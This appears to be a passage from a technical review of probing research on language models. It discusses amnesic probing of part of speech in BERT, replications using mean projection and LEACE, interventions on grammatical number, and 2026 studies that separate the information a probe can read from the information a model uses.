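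The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. In the table, damage increases with the number of directions removed, which depends partly on how many labels a property has. Subtracting the damage from removing random directions raises the rank correlation with probe accuracy from about zero to 0.6, but six properties are too few to establish or rule out a correlation of that size. Elazar and colleagues caution against using these results to rank properties by importance. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues in which properties that were easier to extract, measured by codelength, tended to influence the model's predictions.

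Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can identify features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded that the model does not always use what a probe finds. These conclusions are compatible. If a probe can find a property, it is worth testing whether the model uses it, but the result varies by property.

### Removing too much

Removing part of speech can also remove whatever correlates with it. A word's position in the sentence, for instance, is related to its grammatical role, and a linear probe will use position if that helps. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving BERT the correct tags as extra input and retraining the output layer. For coarse tags, word prediction accuracy recovered from 61.9 to 97.3 percent. The tags are therefore enough to restore word prediction, but the removal may still have taken other information that the retrained layer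 did not need.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. For each tag, mean projection removes the direction from the average hidden state of all other words to the average for words with that tag. LEACE also removes only about one direction per tag, and is proven to remove all linear information about the tags. The table gives the percentage of hidden words that BERT predicted correctly after removal. Before any removal, it was 57.0.

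| Method | Fine tags removed | Random directions | Coarse tags removed | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 13.9 | 4.7 | 33.3 | 54.3 |
| Mean projection | 34.2 | 56.7 | 48.6 | 56.9 |
| LEACE | 37.6 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 56.7 |

With repeated probes, removing random directions reduced accuracy more than removing the fine tags did, so the replication did not reproduce this part of the original result. The number of rounds depends partly on chance, and the replication needed more of them. With the newer methods, removing random directions made almost no difference, while removing either set of tags still clearly reduced accuracy. BERT therefore does use part of speech, but removing the coarse tags lowers its accuracy by only 7 to 8 points, compared with 24 in the original experiment.

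### Hidden states that never occur naturally

Every word has a part of speech, so a hidden state that doesn't encode one is unlike anything BERT's later layers received in training. How those layers respond to it may reveal little about how they normally work.

This objection is strongest for the repeated probes. For fine tags on hidden words, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between the original and altered hidden states was 0.47 for repeated probes, 0.78 for mean projection and 0.86 for LEACE, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. Smaller changes are less likely to cause arbitrary behaviour, but even the states altered by mean projection and LEACE lack a part of speech.

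Another response is to replace the property instead of removing it, for example by turning a singular subject into a plural one. Giulianelli and colleagues did something similar when they moved hidden states towards the correct number, and they checked that the model's predictions for ordinary text stayed nearly the same. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT. In sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door", they hid the verb and altered the number of the subject in the hidden state. They used separate probes to measure two things:

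- Completeness: how fully the intervention changes the subject's number.
- Selectivity: how little it changes the number of the nearer noun, "keys". (This is unrelated to the selectivity of Hewitt and Liang.)

Replacing the number was far more reliable than removing it, as measured by a score that combines completeness and selectivity. No method was reliable in every layer, and more complete changes tended to be less selective. The more reliable interventions also had larger effects on the model's predictions, which is encouraging for the approach. But these scores also come from probes, and a probe may still be able to read the old number after an intervention even if the later layers can't use it.

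Canby and colleagues also answer some of the earlier criticism. Several studies had shown that a model could recover a removed property if researchers trained it further. That matters for erasing a property permanently, but not for a causal test, which measures only what the existing model does.

Removing cell 776 didn't affect agreement between neighbouring words because other cells also carried grammatical number. Similarly, a model can use one copy of a property and fall back on another when a researcher removes the first, so finding no effect doesn't show that the model didn't use the removed copy.

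None of these experiments removed topic. With Saphra and Lopez's hundred articles, mean projection would remove up to 99 directions, about 15 percent of a 650-cell layer, and would erase information about names as well as subjects. Grouping the articles into five subjects would require removing only four directions. If an LSTM uses topic to predict words, removing topic should hurt its predictions of words such as "goal" much more than its predictions of "the". Removing part of speech from BERT had the reverse effect.

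### Probe directions in recent models

Newer transformers also contain information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use, although most recent tests concern properties other than part of speech. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) and *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) both treat the distinction between readable and used information as established. *Steering the Language Axis* gives it as a reason to intervene on the directions that identify a text's language instead of only reading them.

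*Decodability is Not Causality*, a small preprint by Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 model. The model judged statements as true or false under instructions to answer incorrectly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrote each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a set of 16,384. They ranked these directions by how closely they matched the probe's weights, and again by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's answer. Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both rankings.

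Removing directions that ranked high in both changed 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing directions that ranked high only for the probe changed 6 percent, and removing random ones changed 1 percent. The gap was smaller, at 12.2 percent against 8.5 percent, when the directions were ranked on one half of the statements and tested on the other.

Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose the shared directions partly for their influence on the answer. Also, removing a direction that closely matches the probe's weights changes little if that direction is seldom active. When Tiwari and colleagues chose directions by their contribution to the probe's output, removing 16 of them changed 17.6 percent of the answers, nearly three times as many as removing the 16 closest matches did. Comparing weights alone therefore understated how well the probe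 indicates what the model uses.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) studied Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text. A probe on the full hidden state was about equally accurate in every layer, but changing the hidden states along a direction related to vision and language had its largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to that direction narrowed the search to layers 0 to 15 but did not single out layer 5. In a second model, BAGEL, the probe's accuracy varied between layers, but changing the hidden states along a single direction had no effect.

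*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a failure like the one in the Basque LSTM. It tests language models on yes-or-no questions about whether one thing causes another, and on the same questions with cause and effect swapped. It then compares each answer with the output of a linear probe on the hidden state from the same run. The probe could identify the direction of cause and effect in cases where the model's answer did not express it.
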